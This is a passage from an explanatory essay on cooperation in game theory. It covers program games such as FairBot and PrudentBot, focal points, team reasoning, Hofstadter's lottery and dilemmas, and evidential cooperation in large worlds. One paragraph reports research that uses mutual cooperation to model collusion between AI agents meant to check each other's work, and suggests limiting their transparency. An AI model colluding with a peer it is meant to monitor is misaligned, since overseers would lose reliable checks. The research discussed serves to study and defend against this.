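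1. From the two programs' code, S can prove that □A → B and □B → A. If there is a proof that one program cooperates, the other will find it and cooperate.
2. So S can prove that (□A and □B) → (A and B). If there is a proof for each program, both programs cooperate.
3. S can also prove that □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof that both cooperate contains a proof about each of them.
4. Combining these, S can prove that □(A and B) → (A and B).
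5. By Löb's theorem, S can therefore prove "A and B".

There is therefore a proof that Column's program cooperates and another that Row's does. The programs find these proofs when they search, so both cooperate, and the argument doesn't assume that they will act alike.

The outcome depends on what the programs try to prove. Suppose the players instead submit programs that cooperate *unless* they can prove that the other will defect. Both programs then defect, even though this rule sounds more trusting, because every step of the argument still works if A and B now mean that the programs defect.

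A real program can't search through infinitely many proofs. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, discuss a version called DupocBot, short for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation", which checks only proofs up to a certain length. Andrew Critch and colleagues proved in 2022 that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the limit is large enough. This may be surprising, because an endless series of proofs about proofs could not fit within any such limit. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked results of this kind by computer, using the proof assistant Lean. They believe they are the first to do so for programs with limits on the length of their proofs.

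FairBot avoids CliqueBot's problem with trivial differences because the proof depends on what the programs do, not how they are written. Two FairBots written in different programming languages will cooperate. They can even use different formal systems, if those systems have enough in common to support the argument.

### What PrudentBot adds

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. It gets 3, although it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a serious flaw, and they quote Binmore's view that rational behaviour should include being able to exploit bad play. Their solution is PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

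- The other program cooperates with PrudentBot.
- The other program defects against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot itself pass both tests. Barasz and colleagues show that, within the class of programs they study, a program can cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot only if it considers how its opponent would treat a third program, as PrudentBot does in its second test.

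PrudentBot needs a stronger formal system for the second test. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof in Peano Arithmetic that DefectBot cooperates. But an inconsistent system can prove anything, so showing that there is no such proof requires assuming that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. PrudentBot therefore uses Peano Arithmetic for the first test, and for the second it adds the axiom that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

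The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it meets each of the others.

| | Itself | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 5 | 1 | 3 |

PrudentBot does at least as well as the other two in every column, but it isn't the best program against every opponent. For instance, only CliqueBot gets 3 against CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues found several obstacles to defining a best program in any interesting sense. They acknowledged that their programs are often far from efficient.

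### Simulating the other program

If Row's program begins by running Column's to see what it does, and Column's begins by running Row's, neither will ever return an answer. In 2019, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution, a program that uses a small probability, ε, and works as follows.

1. With probability ε, cooperate without looking at the other program.
2. Otherwise, run the other program with one's own code as its input, and do whatever it does.

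Suppose both players submit this program with ε at 5%. Row's program usually simulates Column's, which usually simulates Row's, and so on, but at each level there is a 5% chance that the program cooperates without simulating the other. The chain therefore has 20 levels on average (1/ε), and it runs past 100 levels only about 0.6% of the time. The probability that it never ends is zero. When it ends, the last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies its move, and so on back to the start, so both programs always cooperate.

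DefectBot can take advantage of the unconditional cooperation, but it gains little. It gets 5 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, or 1.2 on average when ε is 5%. An opponent could also randomise. If it cooperates with probability s, Oesterheld's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)s, and the opponent can expect

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)s − (1 − ε)s²

This equals 3 when s is 1. If ε is at most 1/3, no other value of s gives the opponent as much, so two copies of the program are in equilibrium. If ε is larger, an opponent can get slightly more than 3 by occasionally defecting.

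The method requires much less than searching for proofs, since a program only needs to be able to run its opponent. Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with CooperateBot. It can also run forever if its opponent never returns an answer, whereas a search through proofs of limited length always ends. Duclaux and colleagues consider the two approaches closely related, because a successful simulation is itself a proof of what the simulated program does. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer study simulation as a game-theoretic topic in its own right, since interactions with AI agents could differ from those between humans.

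### Players who see only how alike they are

Players may know much less than each other's full code. In 2023, Oesterheld and colleagues studied games in which each program receives only a single number measuring how similar the two programs are, and sets its probability of cooperating based on that number.

For example, suppose each player chooses a threshold between 0 and 1 and cooperates if the reported difference between the players is no larger than that threshold. The reported difference is the gap between their thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. If both choose 0.6, there is no gap, and each player cooperates 60% of the time. If Row lowers her threshold to 0.5, she cooperates less, but Column also sees a larger difference on average, so he cooperates less too.

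| Column's threshold | Row's threshold | Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 60% | 60% | 2.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 40% | 50% | 2.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% | 2.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 60% | 70% | 2.78 |

Row loses by lowering her threshold from 0.6 but gains by lowering it from 0.8. If the players can choose only thresholds, any shared threshold no higher than 2/3 is an equilibrium. At 2/3, each player gets about 2.56, which is much better than mutual defection, but random errors in the reports prevent them from reaching 3.

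The measure of similarity has to reflect how willing a player is to cooperate. If it compared only programming languages, Row could submit DefectBot in the same language as Column's program and be rated identical to him. She would then get 5 whenever he cooperated.

Duclaux and colleagues study partial information more generally. In their model, each program receives probabilities for what the other program might be, which depend on the program the other player actually submitted but may not identify it. If they do identify it, the game is the ordinary program game. If they are the same whatever the other player submits, a program has nothing to react to, and its author is in effect just choosing C or D. Cooperation therefore requires that switching to a less cooperative program would change the probabilities the other program receives.

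In Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency let players sustain more cooperation in equilibrium. It also increased cooperation in an evolutionary model in which successful programs become more common. This result worries them because they use mutual cooperation to model collusion between AI agents that are supposed to check each other's work. They suggest that designers of such checks should control how much the agents can find out about one another.

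### Submitting a program and being predicted

Cooperation in a program game does not require any departure from causal decision theory. When Row decides which program to submit, she can treat Column's choice of program as fixed. His program will read hers, so she can still affect what it *does*. If he has submitted CliqueBot, submitting CliqueBot causes his program to cooperate, and submitting DefectBot causes it to defect. If she thinks there is a probability c that he has submitted CliqueBot, and that he has otherwise submitted DefectBot, then

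U(CliqueBot) = 3c + (1 − c) = 1 + 2c

U(DefectBot) = 1

A causal decision theorist will therefore submit CliqueBot if c is greater than zero. The same reasoning applies to the thresholds, because Row's choice of threshold affects the difference that Column sees. In the dilemma against a twin, by contrast, Row's choice does not affect how similar the players are.

The causal argument works only because Row's program then makes her move for her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this point about the mathematician Nigel Howard, who studied games in which players choose strategies that depend on each other's strategies. (He is not the Howard who described the self-recognising program.) Some of these games have equilibria in which both players cooperate. But if choosing such a strategy only means forming an intention that others can see, it is unclear why anyone should expect a player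 to carry it out when they would do better by ignoring it. Danielson avoids the problem by treating a strategy as an algorithm that defines a kind of player, not as an intention.

Now suppose that Row makes her own choice instead of submitting a program. Column cooperates only if he predicts that she will, and he is right 90% of the time whichever way she chooses. This is Christiano's reciprocity without the other two motives. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, since she expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, but a causal decision theorist defects.

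As in Newcomb's problem, the causal theorist would have been glad to bind herself to cooperate before Column made his prediction. If he based it on whether she was bound and was still right 90% of the time, being bound would be worth 1.3 points to her. If she were writing a program to play for her, she would not want it to reason causally, because it would then defect after Column had read its code, and he could foresee that. A functional decision theorist would cooperate without binding herself.

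## Coordination without communication

In the prisoner's dilemma, both players can see which outcome would be good for them, but each would gain by departing from it. In other games, the players all want to match one another or divide up roles, so nobody is tempted to depart, and they fail only if they guess wrongly what the others will do. If they can't talk, read each other's code or predict each other reliably, they need some other reason to expect their choices to fit together.

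### Focal points

Suppose you have to meet a stranger in New York tomorrow, and neither of you can contact the other to settle a time or place. Any place will do if you both choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling put this question to his students. According to the American Economic Association, many of them said they would wait under the clock in Grand Central Station at noon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling introduced the term *focal point* for an option that stands out, so that each player expects the others to choose it.

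He also asked 42 people to choose heads or tails, telling them that they would win if they matched a partner, and 36 chose heads. Two people drawn at random from this group would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they tossed coins. Matching on heads pays the same as matching on tails, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer heads. The players have to use something else, such as the habit of saying "heads" first.

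*The Nature of Salience* (Mehta, Starmer and Sugden, 1994) compared two groups of about ninety students each. One group answered a list of open questions, and the other answered the same questions while trying to match the answers of an unknown partner. The table gives the most common answers.

| Question | Simply answering | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A boy's name | John (9%) | John (50%) |
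| A day of the year | 25 December (6%) | 25 December (44%) |
| A colour | Blue (39%) | Red (59%) |
| A number | 7 (11%) | 1 (40%) |

The students who were trying to match agreed far more often. They seem to have looked for an answer that a stranger would have a reason to single out, such as 1, which is the smallest positive whole number. If they had only predicted what people would say when left to themselves, they would have chosen blue and 7.

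### Why both players choose High

An option can also stand out because it has a higher payoff. In the game Hi-Lo, two players each get 2 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ. Almost everyone thinks it obvious that both should choose High, but standard game theory has trouble explaining why.

Let q be the probability that Column chooses High. Then

U(High) = 2q

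U(Low) = 1 − q

and Row should choose High if q is more than 1/3. In the prisoner's dilemma she needed no opinion about Column, but here she needs to estimate q. Column is trying to work out the same thing about her. If each expects High, both should choose High, and if each expects Low, both should choose Low. Best-reply reasoning tells Row how to respond to an expectation without telling her which expectation to start from. *Team Reasoning* points out a third equilibrium, in which each player chooses High with probability 1/3. They would then get only 2/3 each on average, which is less than they would get by both choosing Low.

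The reasoning can start with an imagined naive player who chooses at random. A slightly more sophisticated player gives the best reply to him, which is High, because 1/2 is more than 1/3. The best reply to her is also High, and so on for each more sophisticated player. But the answer depends entirely on how the naive player chooses. If he chose Low 70% of the time, perhaps because it came first on the page, the same steps would lead everyone to Low. Two players who know each other to be rational also have no obvious reason to start with someone who is not in the game.

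Hofstadter's superrational players would compare only both choosing High with both choosing Low, and so would choose High. This conclusion is easier to accept here than his conclusion in the prisoner's dilemma, because both choosing High is also a Nash equilibrium: Row would lose by switching to Low even if Column's choice of High were held fixed. A critic can still ask why Row may ignore the outcomes in which they choose differently.

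The economists Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach proposed another explanation, *team reasoning*. A player who reasons as a member of a team asks "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do?" She works out which combination of acts would be best for the team and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both to choose High, so she chooses High. To reason this way, she must see herself as a member of the team, and on Sugden's account she must also have certain beliefs about whether the others reason this way.

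Both kinds of reasoning lead to High, but a superrational player compares only outcomes in which everyone follows the same rule, while a team reasoner can also consider giving the players different parts. If a lone defector in the prisoner's dilemma got 10, a team that wanted the highest total would have one player defect and the other cooperate. Their payoffs would total 10, compared with 6 from mutual cooperation, although they would still have to settle who does which.

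Hofstadter's player and a team reasoner also have different goals. Hofstadter's player wants money for herself, so she loses her reason to cooperate if she learns that Column has already defected. With the usual payoffs, a team reasoner who still counts Column as a member would cooperate even then, because the pair would get 5 in total instead of 2.

Experimenters can distinguish team reasoning from replying to a naive player by adding an option. Suppose each player sees three identical discs, in an order that varies from screen to screen. Matching on either of two discs pays each player 10, and matching on the third pays each 9. The players have no shared way to distinguish the two better discs, so if both aim for 10 they will match only half the time and get 5 on average. They do better as a team if both choose the disc worth 9. But a player who expects the other to choose at random will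 choose a disc worth 10, and so will a player who expects the other to reason that way.

Faillo, Smerilli and Sugden (2017), in *Bounded best-response and collective-optimality reasoning in coordination games*, studied games with three equilibria, two of which were interchangeable. They found that players were less inclined to reason about what was best collectively if the odd option was worse for both players than either of the others taken alone, like the 9 here, and more inclined to if it gave them more equal payoffs. People's sense of belonging to a group seems to matter only a little. In *Testing team reasoning*, an attempt to manipulate it online did not have the expected effect. How closely people identified with the others correlated at 0.18 with choosing as a team reasoner would, which accounts for about 3% of the variation.

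### The Platonia Dilemma

Players who choose alike do well in Hi-Lo, but in Hofstadter's Platonia Dilemma they are certain to fail. An oil trillionaire writes to twenty leading rational thinkers, offering a billion dollars to anyone who sends him a telegram within 48 hours, but only if nobody else does. The recipients don't know who the others are, any attempt to find out cancels the offer, and the winner must agree not to share the money.

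Sending a telegram can't hurt a player, since she has no chance of winning without one. But if all twenty reason this way and send one, they all lose, as they do if nobody sends one. The best outcome is for exactly one player to send a telegram, but the players have no focal point for choosing who it should be. They can't use a rule such as "let the oldest of us reply" because they don't know who the others are.

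Hofstadter's solution is for everyone to follow the same procedure but let chance separate them. Each player rolls a die that tells her to reply with probability p. The probability that exactly one of them replies is

20 × p × (1 − p)¹⁹

The probability that exactly one of the 20 players replies is highest when each replies with probability 1/20, so each player should roll a twenty-sided die and reply only if one particular face comes up. With N players, the best probability is 1/N.

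| Number of replies | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 35.8% |
| Exactly one | 37.7% |
| Two or more | 26.4% |

Each player therefore has just under a 2% chance of winning. With more players, the chance that somebody wins falls slightly, towards about 36.8%. A raffle would always produce exactly one winner, but the players can't hold one without communicating.

### Keeping to a bad roll

Nineteen times out of twenty, a player's roll will mean that she should not reply. She has no chance of winning if she follows it, so she may wonder why she shouldn't send a telegram anyway. If the other nineteen follow their rolls, sending one would give her a 37.7% chance of getting the billion.

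Hofstadter replied that a player who ignores a bad roll never really decided to abide by the die, because a decision shows in what one does, not in what one said beforehand. For people who doubt their willpower, he suggested a button that rolls a die and then sends or withholds the telegram, with no chance to intervene. He thought a superrational player wouldn't need the button.

His answer explains what it takes to have made a genuine decision, but people can change their minds, and he does not explain why that would be a mistake here. Once a player has seen that she rolled badly, shared reasoning gives her only a weak reason to hold back. If she changes her mind and replies, she can expect the others who rolled badly to do so for the same reason, in which case everyone replies and she gets nothing. But she also gets nothing if she holds back, so she does better by replying if there is even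 a tiny chance that the others will follow their dice rolls whatever she does.

She has a stronger reason to hold back if she chooses a policy, as an updateless agent does. If everyone adopts the same policy, replying only after a good roll gives her almost a 2% chance of winning, as judged before the roll, while replying regardless of the roll gives her none. As in counterfactual mugging, she has to act on the earlier odds after she knows the outcome. The button avoids this problem because, like a submitted program, it leaves her with no further decision.

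### The Luring Lottery

Hofstadter ended his June 1983 column with a lottery. Anyone could enter by sending in a postcard asking for any number of tickets, and he would draw one winner. The prize was $1,000,000 divided by the total number of tickets, so the winner would get the full million only if one reader entered and asked for a single ticket.

*Scientific American* had a circulation of about a million. Hofstadter guessed that 100,000 of its readers did more than glance at the column and about 10,000 read it carefully and thought seriously about the lottery. If all 10,000 were superrational, each would roll a die with many sides and ask for one ticket only if a particular side came up. Two entries would not forfeit the prize this time, so they could use a die with fewer than 10,000 sides to reduce the risk that nobody entered. The last column of the table counts the prize as zero when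 nobody enters.

| Sides on the die | Entries, on average | Chance that nobody enters | Prize, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 0.5 | 61% | $346,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% | $485,000 |
| 6,667 | 1.5 | 22% | $517,000 |
| 3,000 | 3.3 | 4% | $380,000 |

Hofstadter recommended a die with 6,667 sides, which would have given each reader about one chance in 13,000 of winning. But readers would have had a strong incentive to ignore the die. If everyone else followed it, a reader who sent in one ticket regardless of the roll could expect about $345,000, compared with about $52 from following it.

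At least one reader did use chance to decide whether to enter, although he later argued that superrationality is a mistake. The programmer Hal Finney (2006) recalled in a mailing-list discussion that he had estimated 100,000 players and decided to enter with a probability of one in 100,000. He made up a five-digit number, then picked another from a book of random numbers with his eyes closed. The numbers didn't match, so he stayed out. His method was close to Hofstadter's, but his estimate was ten times as high. If all of Hofstadter's 10,000 serious readers had used Finney's odds, there would have been a chance of about 90% that nobody entered. People who reason alike about a game can still fail to coordinate because they disagree about how many of them are playing.

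Hofstadter received over 2,000 entries. Of these, 1,133 were for one ticket, 33 for a million, nine for a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros) and 14 for a googolplex (a 1 followed by a googol zeros). Others used ideas from mathematical logic to define numbers so large that Hofstadter doubted anyone could determine which was the largest, and the prize was effectively zero.

Many people who asked for one ticket congratulated themselves on cooperating. Hofstadter disagreed, because a true cooperator would have rolled a die and almost certainly sent nothing. If those 1,133 people had been the only entrants, the winner would have received about $883. He was also unimpressed by readers who stayed out without rolling, since nobody would win if everyone did that.

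The enormous numbers look like sheer folly, but best-reply reasoning also pushes the numbers upwards. If the other readers ask for W tickets in total and one more reader asks for n, she can expect

1,000,000 × n/(n + W)²

because she wins with probability n/(n + W) and the prize is $1,000,000/(n + W). This is highest when n equals W, so her best reply is to ask for as many tickets as everyone else put together. Once there are three or more such players, they cannot all do this, and each will always want to raise her number. Even so, asking for a googolplex makes sense only if the others are asking for about that many. Hofstadter suspected that nearly everyone who asked for more than a million tickets expected to be the only one.

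### Wolf's Dilemma

The logician Bob Wolf, who had defected when Hofstadter tried the prisoner's dilemma on his friends, invented a game in which doubt alone can ruin the outcome. Twenty people from your high school class, including you, sit in separate cubicles, each with a button and ten minutes to think. If nobody pushes the button, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone does, those who pushed get $100 and the rest get nothing.

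Hofstadter thought it obvious that everyone should refrain. He was amazed when Wolf said he would push without qualms, even if the other players were all logicians. Hofstadter observed that a player in the prisoner's dilemma defects because she hopes the others will choose differently from her, whereas a player here pushes because she fears they will.

Refraining is worth more on average than pushing if the chance that all nineteen others refrain is above 10%. If each of them independently refrains with probability r, that chance is r¹⁹, so r has to be above about 88.6%. Refraining can therefore be worth more even with a small doubt about each of the others. If each has a 5% chance of pushing, for example, refraining is still worth $377 on average.

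But the doubt can grow, in a process Hofstadter called "reverberant doubt". You waver slightly because one of the others might. Then you realise that if you are wavering, the others probably are too, which is a much better reason to worry, and they can all work this out as well. Suppose the players all know that 5% of people would push regardless of what they expected. Another 10% are cautious and will push if their chance of getting the $1,000 is below 45%. The rest want the most money on average, so they push if the chance is below 10%.

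1. With 5% of people pushing, there is a 38% chance that all nineteen others will refrain. That is too low for the cautious people, so they push too.
2. Now 15% of people are pushing, and the chance drops to less than 5%. That is too low for everyone else.
3. Everyone pushes and gets $100.

If only 3% of people were certain to push, the chance in the first step would be 56%. The cautious people would not push, and the slide would never start. Hofstadter thought that very intelligent players might do worse than slow ones because they see the danger sooner.

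A superrational player could answer that her resolve not to push is as good a sign of the others' choices as her wavering. Everyone gets $1,000 if they all refrain and $100 if they all push, so she should refrain. This argument is sound if all twenty players reason the same way, but a single exception can defeat it. In Wolf's Dilemma, nineteen players who refrain get nothing if the twentieth pushes, whereas in Hofstadter's twenty-player prisoner's dilemma, eight players who reason alike do better by all cooperating than by all defecting, even if the other twelve defect.

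The danger from a small doubt depends on how many people must refrain. In a grimmer version, each person who pushes has a 10% chance of being shot, and if N people refrain, each of them has a 1/N² chance. Someone who refrains alone is sure to die, but if all twenty refrain, each faces a risk of only 1 in 400. Refraining is safer than pushing as long as at least three others refrain. If each of the others had only a 50% chance of refraining, a player who refrained would have about a 1% chance of dying, so a small doubt about the others would not lead everyone to push.

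Economists have studied a game with a similar weakness. Bornstein and colleagues (2002) describe an experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues in which each of 14 to 16 players chose a whole number from 1 to 7. A player's earnings rose with the lowest number chosen in the group and fell the further her own number was above it. Everyone earned the most if all of them chose 7, but one cautious player could reduce the others' earnings by choosing a low number. Bornstein and colleagues consider the result one of the clearest examples of a group failing to coordinate on its best outcome.

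### Players who are not equal

In the games so far, the players are in the same position, so the rule that is best for one is best for all. This changes when their positions differ. Suppose Row puts $30 into a joint venture and Column puts in $10, and the venture ends up with $100. Each must write down a claim without consulting the other. If the claims add up to no more than $100, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise, both get nothing. They could use any of several rules to choose their claims.

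| Rule | Row's claim | Column's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Split the total equally | $50 | $50 |
| Return what each put in and split the profit equally | $60 | $40 |
| Divide in proportion to what each put in | $75 | $25 |

Each rule works if both players follow it. But if Row claims in proportion and Column claims half, their claims total $125 and both get nothing. Asking which rule would be best for her if both followed it doesn't help Row, because her answer is the third and Column's is the first. Choosing a policy as if they did not yet know who would be Row and who would be Column doesn't help either, because every rule gives the players an average of $50. Fourny's elimination of outcomes selects an outcome in some unequal games, but not in a game like the choice between boxing and ballet.

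A focal point may let people coordinate without communicating. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games* mentions two that come from the payoffs themselves, an equal split and the division with the highest total. Schelling thought that focal points matter even when people can talk. The last moment before a deadline is in effect a game without communication, so players who know which agreement would stand out then can expect it while they are still bargaining.

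Focal points are less reliable when the players want different things. In *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited*, Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich (2008) concluded that even a tiny difference between the players' payoffs may make many of them fail to coordinate. If one meeting place is slightly better for Row and another slightly better for Column, each has a reason to wonder whether the other will hold out for the place he or she prefers. Schelling thought that players in this position must accept whatever signal is available, but they have to trust each other to see it that way.

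In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) explains that identical players avoid the problem because, if they follow identical strategies, neither can expect to gain at the other's expense. Players who are not identical may disagree about who should get most of the gains, in which case they face a negotiation rather than a simple decision. Armstrong's theory relies on self-confirming linkings, and in the joint venture each rule for dividing the gains provides one. "We will both split the total equally" comes true if both players believe it, and so does "We will both divide in proportion". Armstrong therefore says his theory is incomplete until the players have a fair, or at least agreed, method of dividing gains. He assumes they have one, since the problems he wants to solve do not depend on which method it is.

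He also imagines a magical brand, X, that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with anyone else who does. People with brand X can rely on one another, but they need not cooperate with people who bear brand Y, even if Y works the same way. A rule of fairness can divide people similarly. Row believes in dividing by contribution and Column believes in equal shares. Each would have reached a fair settlement with anyone who shared their rule, but together they claim $125 and get nothing.

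## Choices correlated with very many others

In a single game between strangers, the correlation between their choices is probably too weak to give either of them a reason to cooperate. A weak correlation could matter far more if it linked a player's choice to the choices of billions of others. Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that everyone is in this position, because the universe probably contains a vast number of agents who reason somewhat as we do. People who care what happens in distant places would then have a reason to serve those agents' values here, since doing so is evidence that the agents will do the same for them. Researchers now call the idea *evidential cooperation in large worlds*.

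### Trading without contact

Suppose, as in one of Oesterheld's examples, that Mara cares only about reducing suffering and lives in a place with little of it left. She can reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 by her values, or build a happy society full of art and science, which is worth 100 to distant agents with other values. Another agent, who lives elsewhere, cares mainly about art. Her world has plenty of art but also wars and suffering animals, and she could relieve much of that suffering with little harm to her own aims. Neither agent can affect the other or find out what she did. But if they reason alike, Mara's decision to build the society is evidence that the art lover will relieve suffering in her own world, and Mara wants less suffering wherever it occurs.

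Several theories in physics imply that enough distant agents exist, including the theory that space is infinite and the many-worlds interpretation. Oesterheld thinks the argument matters little between people on Earth, because they usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide, and they can reward or punish each other over time.

The agents Mara helps don't have to be the ones who help her, as with Drescher's Ann, Ben and Carla. Oesterheld imagines a long line of people, each of whom can keep $2 or give $5 to the next person. If they don't know their places, each should give, since there is almost certainly someone before her who reasons as she does. If they know their places, the first person has nobody to receive from, so she keeps her money. The second can work this out and keeps hers, and so on down the line. They avoid this if they choose a policy before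 learning their places.

### How many agents it takes

A small model, meant only as an illustration, shows how the number of agents matters.

- N other agents belong in equal numbers to K value systems, one of which is Mara's.
- Helping costs the helper's own values 1 and gives b to one of the other value systems, chosen at random.
- If Mara helps, the probability that each of the others helps rises by c.

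About cN more agents will help if Mara does. Of these, cN/K share her values, and each of them costs those values 1. On average, another cN/K have different values and happen to choose hers, and each of them gives her values b. Mara's own help costs 1, so she should help if

(cN/K)(b − 1) > 1

Suppose c is 0.01, K is 100 and b is 2. With 1,000 other agents, the left-hand side is 0.1, so she should not help. With 1,000,000, it is 100, so she should. If she helps in the second case, a hundred more agents who share her values also help others, which is a loss of 100 by her values, and a hundred more agents with different values help further hers, which is a gain of 200. Subtracting the loss of 1 from her own help leaves a net gain of 99.

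If b is 1, no number of agents is enough. Oesterheld describes a queen who cares only about making paperclips and a king who cares only about making staples, each with a hundred tons of steel. Any steel that one spends on the other's goal is lost to their own, so no trade would benefit both.

Multiplying a tiny correlation by a huge population may look like Pascal's mugging, in which someone promises a reward so large that even a very small chance of getting it seems worth paying for. Oesterheld replies that Mara isn't betting on one unlikely event. If a billion agents are each 1% more likely to help, she can be confident that about ten million more will. This reply works if she knows that c is 0.01. If she suspects that c might be zero, her doubt applies to all the agents at once, so a larger population doesn't average it out.

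### Correlation with agents who share one's values

The model assumes that Mara's choice is equally good evidence about everyone. Suppose instead that it raises the probability of helping by s for agents who share her values and by d for agents who don't. She should then help if

(N/K)(bd − s) > 1

With a million agents, b at 2 and d at 0.01, raising s from 0.01 to 0.03 reverses the result. Three hundred more agents who share her values now help, giving up 300 in total, and the gain to her values is still only 200. A larger universe would increase her loss. Mara has a reason to help only if s is less than b times d, however many agents there are.

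Oesterheld argues that people's choices can correlate with those of others who have different values, not only with those of near-copies, who would mostly share their values. He reasons that a decision theory can serve almost any goal. Even sadists who reasoned alike would do better by cooperating in a game that paid them in hours of torture. He also observes that Yudkowsky and the researcher Brian Tomasik both take non-causal links seriously but have quite different values. These examples show that people can reason alike without wanting the same things, but not how often this happens. Oesterheld expects some connection between values and ways of reasoning, but thinks it very unlikely to be strong enough to matter much. To defeat the argument, s would have to be a hundred times d when the gain is 100 to 1, as in Mara's original choice, but only twice d when the gain is 2 to 1.

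Christiano found a similar limit when he extended his wormhole game, in which cooperating gives a player a 1% risk of death and defecting gives the other player a 2% risk. In a single game, kindness, correlation and reciprocity have to add up to more than a half. Now suppose that pairs of players throughout a very large universe face the same choice. If Mara cooperates, she should expect slightly more of the others to cooperate too. The extra risk falls on the players whose choices correlate with hers, while the benefit is spread over everyone they might meet. Let c now be the strength of each player's correlation with Mara, and w how much she cares about that player. She should cooperate if

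2 × average(c) × average(w) > average(c × w)

If how much she cares about players is unrelated to how strongly they correlate with her, the right-hand side is average(c) × average(w). She should then cooperate however small both averages are, as long as neither is zero. Suppose she cares about one player in a hundred as much as she cares about herself, and not at all about the rest. She would probably defect in a single game against a stranger, but in the large universe she should cooperate unless the players she cares about correlate with her more than twice as strongly as the average player does.

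A selfish player cares only about herself, and her choice is perfectly correlated with itself. If there are M players, average(w) and average(c × w) are both 1/M, so the condition becomes average(c) > 1/2. This is the same threshold as for a selfish player in a single game, and it doesn't depend on the size of the universe. Someone who cares only about people very similar to herself gains little more, because their choices are also the most likely to match hers.

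The argument requires a player to care what happens far away, though Christiano's use of survival as the stake can make it seem to require kindness towards other agents. A reader objected that an agent that wanted only paperclips would also have a reason to cooperate. Christiano replied that a player does have to care what happens to other agents, though these might be other paperclip makers. But the player doesn't have to care about the agents themselves, since it is enough to want there to be paperclips far away too.

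Christiano thinks weak correlations can also make reciprocity more powerful. Suppose Column cooperates with people he expects to cooperate, but all he can tell about Row is that she tends to overthink things. Row's cooperation is slight evidence that overthinkers in general cooperate, and therefore that players like Column expect them to. Overthinkers bear the losses from cooperating and also receive the gains, so if Row cares about overthinkers fairly evenly, a small correlation may again be enough to give her reason to cooperate. Christiano is least sure of his assumption that Column's beliefs about overthinkers are right on average.

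### Agreeing on a compromise without bargaining

In the illustration, helpers choose a value system at random. Real agents would have to decide how much to do for each value system. Oesterheld proposes that they all maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values. Campaigners on opposite sides of an issue, for instance, should support something they both value instead of spending money to cancel each other out.

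*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) gives a formal argument for using the same weights. If two agents weigh the value systems differently, each can usually do slightly more for the values she can serve more easily, and everyone gains. But the argument doesn't determine what the weights should be. Oesterheld suggested adjusting each value system's scale so that all have the same variance across possible outcomes. In Treutlein's counterexample, this rule makes one player give up 1 point so that the other gains 3. The first player gets nothing in return, so she would have no reason to join the compromise.

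Treutlein prefers the *Nash bargaining solution*, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without a compromise. In one example, Alice has 10 units of a resource and Bob has 5. Alice's values gain 1 from every unit either player spends on them, while Bob's values gain less from each additional unit the same player spends on them. Without a compromise, Alice's values get 10 and Bob's about 3.16. Under the Nash solution, each player spends about 1.85 units on Bob's values and the rest on Alice's. Alice's values then get about 11.3 and Bob's about 3.85.

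Distant agents do not bargain with each other, but Treutlein hopes that the solution could act as a focal point, because agents looking for a compromise that meets a few plausible requirements may find the same one. Treutlein also proves that the solution is a dependency equilibrium if the players would otherwise reach a Nash equilibrium, but so are many other outcomes. The solution can also be unstable, because a group of players may do better by leaving the compromise and cooperating only among themselves.

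The model allows for agents who don't know who else exists. Each agent has a *type*, which covers her values and circumstances, and her own type affects how common she thinks the other types are. When there are very many agents, a type gains from a compromise if

(what other types would do for its values, weighted by how common it thinks they are) > (what its own members would give up, weighted by how common it thinks they are)

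Treutlein includes in these weights any doubts about whether other agents reason similarly enough. An agent who is sure that all the relevant agents share her type has nobody to trade with.

Gains can shrink quickly even when she is less sure than that. Suppose there are two types, each agent has one unit to spend, and the value of an agent's spending on a value system is the square root of the amount spent. Both types assign the same probability to another agent being of the other type. The best symmetric compromise is then as follows.

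| Probability of the other type | Share each agent gives to the other type's values | Gain over no compromise |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.6% |

Agents who expect fewer partners also give less to each other, which reduces their gains a second time. Treutlein, following Armstrong, calls this a "double decrease". The gains fall more slowly if returns diminish faster, as when value grows with the logarithm of spending.

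### Unknown correlations and unknown values

Mara cannot measure how her choices correlate with those of agents she will never observe. In a large enough universe, she may not need a precise figure. In the original illustration, which has a trillion agents, c only has to exceed one in ten billion. But she does need to know that c is positive. Oesterheld argues that if she learned that one randomly chosen agent had helped, she should raise her estimate of how many others do. Agents also can't all be negatively correlated with one another. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same.

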